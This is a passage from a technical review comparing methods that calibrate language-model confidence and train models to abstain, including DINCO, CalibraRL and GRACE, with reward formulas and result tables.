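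In the main tests, DINCO used five samples and five rivals. Each cell of the table gives calibration error first, then AUROC.

| Confidence score | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240, 0.817 | 0.547, 0.644 | 0.409, 0.617 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.149, 0.819 | 0.263, 0.800 | 0.098, 0.773 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.236, 0.785 | 0.220, 0.750 | 0.170, 0.748 |
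| P(True) after normalisation | 0.171, 0.853 | 0.164, 0.729 | 0.105, 0.662 |
| DINCO | 0.097, 0.879 | 0.089, 0.786 | 0.088, 0.762 |

DINCO had the lowest calibration error in all three settings. It also ranked Qwen's answers best, and agreement remained worse even with 100 samples. For the two larger models, the probability of the answer's tokens ranked answers about as well, so a developer who only wanted to withhold the least reliable 30% of those models' answers would have gained little from DINCO. Without token probabilities, DINCO's AUROC for GPT-4.1 fell to 0.605, well below agreement's.

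Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, tested DINCO on four small models and 2,000 questions. It lowered calibration error and improved ranking on three of them, compared with the models' stated confidence. On the fourth, Gemma 2 2B, calibration error rose from 0.256 to 0.408. The researchers attribute the increase to the weights, but DINCO also picked less accurate answers for that model, which may explain part of it.

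The paper's own method trains a model to state confidence closer to a normalised P(True). The normalisation is a softmax without DINCO's safeguard, so five answers receive 0.20 each whether they all have a P(True) of 0 or all have a P(True) of 1. After training, calibration error was 0.050 to 0.110, no higher than DINCO's on any model, but AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.64. On Phi 3.5 Mini, AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.52, so the better-calibrated scores would have been less useful for deciding which questions to answer.

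### Rewards for answering and abstaining

Other researchers train the answering model to abstain. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, do this for models that answer from retrieved passages, using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. An answer earns

$$r_{\text{answer}} = 2y - 1 - 0.5\,(c-y)^2$$

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the average probability of the answer's tokens. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns −1.41, and one with a confidence of 0.3 earns −1.05.

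The reward for abstaining depends on how well the model does when it does answer the same question. Training draws 32 responses to each question and counts the right and wrong answers among them. From these counts, it estimates the probability q that the model's answers to this question are right less than half the time:

$$r_{\text{abstain}} = 0.5\,(2q-1)$$

If 2 answers are right, 10 are wrong and the other 20 responses are abstentions, q is about 0.99 and each abstention earns 0.49. If 10 are right and 2 are wrong, each abstention earns −0.49. Abstaining is therefore always better than a wrong answer and never better than a right one, and needless abstention is penalized. But if all 32 responses are abstentions, they all earn zero, so the model learns nothing from the question, even if abstaining was needless.

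The main comparison is with TruthRL, an earlier method that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The published scores are enough to calculate the share of all questions that each system answered correctly and incorrectly. The table lists the TruthRL figure before the CalibraRL figure.

| Model and questions | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 53.1% → 38.6% | 33.7% → 26.5% | 19.4% → 12.1% |
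| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 87.2% → 75.9% | 68.3% → 60.9% | 18.9% → 15.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 47.2% → 36.2% | 24.5% → 20.7% | 22.7% → 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 57.3% → 54.2% | 31.3% → 30.6% | 26.0% → 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 78.9% → 78.6% | 59.7% → 63.2% | 19.3% → 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 47.3% → 44.8% | 23.9% → 26.3% | 23.4% → 18.5% |

With Qwen on TriviaQA, CalibraRL and TruthRL answered at nearly the same rate, and CalibraRL clearly did better, with fewer wrong answers and more right ones. With Llama, much of the improvement came from answering less. On TriviaQA, CalibraRL lost almost two right answers for every wrong one it avoided. But if TruthRL had abstained at random to match CalibraRL's answering rates, it would still have given 1.5 to 2 points more wrong answers, so answering less explains only part of Llama's improvement. Each result comes from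 one training run.

Confidence in the remaining answers was still too high. On HotpotQA, the trained Llama model was right on 57% of the questions it answered, with a calibration error of 35 points, so its mean confidence could have been as high as 92%. The results also do not separate questions whose passages lacked the answer from questions whose passages the model misread.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, do make that separation. They build training examples in which the supporting passages are either present or replaced with distracting ones. The model must either quote evidence and answer, or declare the evidence insufficient, after which it may still offer a guess. A response in the right format earns these rewards:

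| Model's decision | Evidence present | Evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes evidence and answers | 1.5, plus a content reward | 0.5 |
| Declares the evidence insufficient | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The content reward measures how closely the quotation and answer match the reference. Abstaining needlessly and answering without support both earn 0.5. Unlike CalibraRL, the scheme does not penalise a wrong answer when the evidence is present. Such an answer loses only part of the content reward, so it earns at least as much as a justified abstention.

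This gives the model an incentive to answer. If the evidence is present with probability p and the model expects a content reward of c, answering has the higher expected reward whenever

$$p > \frac{1}{2+c}$$

With c = 1, the model does better by answering even when the probability that the evidence is present is only 34%.

The next table compares prompted models with the same models after GRACE training. The figures depend on whether retrieval found the supporting passages that the benchmark lists. QASPER contains questions about scientific papers.

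| Model and questions | Right when evidence was present | Declared the gap when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, QASPER | 78.8% → 74.3% | 42.2% → 74.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, HotpotQA | 89.5% → 91.6% | 60.8% → 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | 70.6% → 70.1% | 30.7% → 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 27.4% → 88.9% | 89.2% → 44.6% |

For Qwen on QASPER, training prevented about 82 unsupported answers but also about 55 correct ones. When the researchers supplied all the supporting passages, so that the model had no reason to abstain, training lowered its accuracy from 83.6% to 76.4%. On HotpotQA, training had the opposite effect on Llama, which had previously declined too often. Afterwards it answered far more questions correctly but missed more than half of the gaps in the evidence.

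Other trained models in the comparison were more extreme. On QASPER, TrustAlign-8B flagged 98% of the gaps but correctly answered only 10% of the questions with evidence. ARENA-8B correctly answered 69% of the questions with evidence but flagged almost none of the gaps. According to Zhao and colleagues, ARENA's reward does not allow for missing evidence, so a guess is always worth making.

### Confident errors at an equal answering rate

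None of these trials measured confident errors at an equal answering rate when the right answer was missing from the candidates. The table shows which parts of the test each trial covered.

| Approach | Separate results for omission | Measured confidence | Equal answering rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with a reject option | Partly | Yes, through a threshold | No, 87% and 56% |
| "None of the above" as a warning | No | Yes, by ranking | No |
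| Answer presented as the user's | No | Yes | No |
| DINCO | No | Yes | No |
| CalibraRL | No | Yes, for answered questions | Nearly, in one of six comparisons |
| GRACE | Yes, for missing passages | No | No |

Rho and Lee came closest. Their system accepted 54% of unacceptable winners before the change and 16% after it. But in some of those cases, one of the other 31 answers may have been acceptable, so the right answer was not always missing. GRACE has the clearest split between questions with and without evidence, but its accuracy on questions with evidence treats both wrong answers and needless abstentions as errors, so the answering rate cannot be calculated from the published scores.

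Tests of the approaches from earlier sections have similar gaps. Joren and colleagues compared their sufficiency-and-confidence rule at equal answering rates but reported only overall accuracy. Azizi counted omissions under conformal methods but let the share of sets with a catch-all label vary. Julka's three-check rule answered too few questions for a useful comparison.

Some of these trials could supply the missing figures with little extra work. Kapikiran and colleagues already have four answers to every question. If they graded all four, they could identify the questions with no right candidate. They could then set a threshold on p_none that withholds, say, 30% of all answers, and use P(True) to withhold the same share of the same chosen answers. This would show which score lets through fewer wrong answers to the questions with no right candidate.
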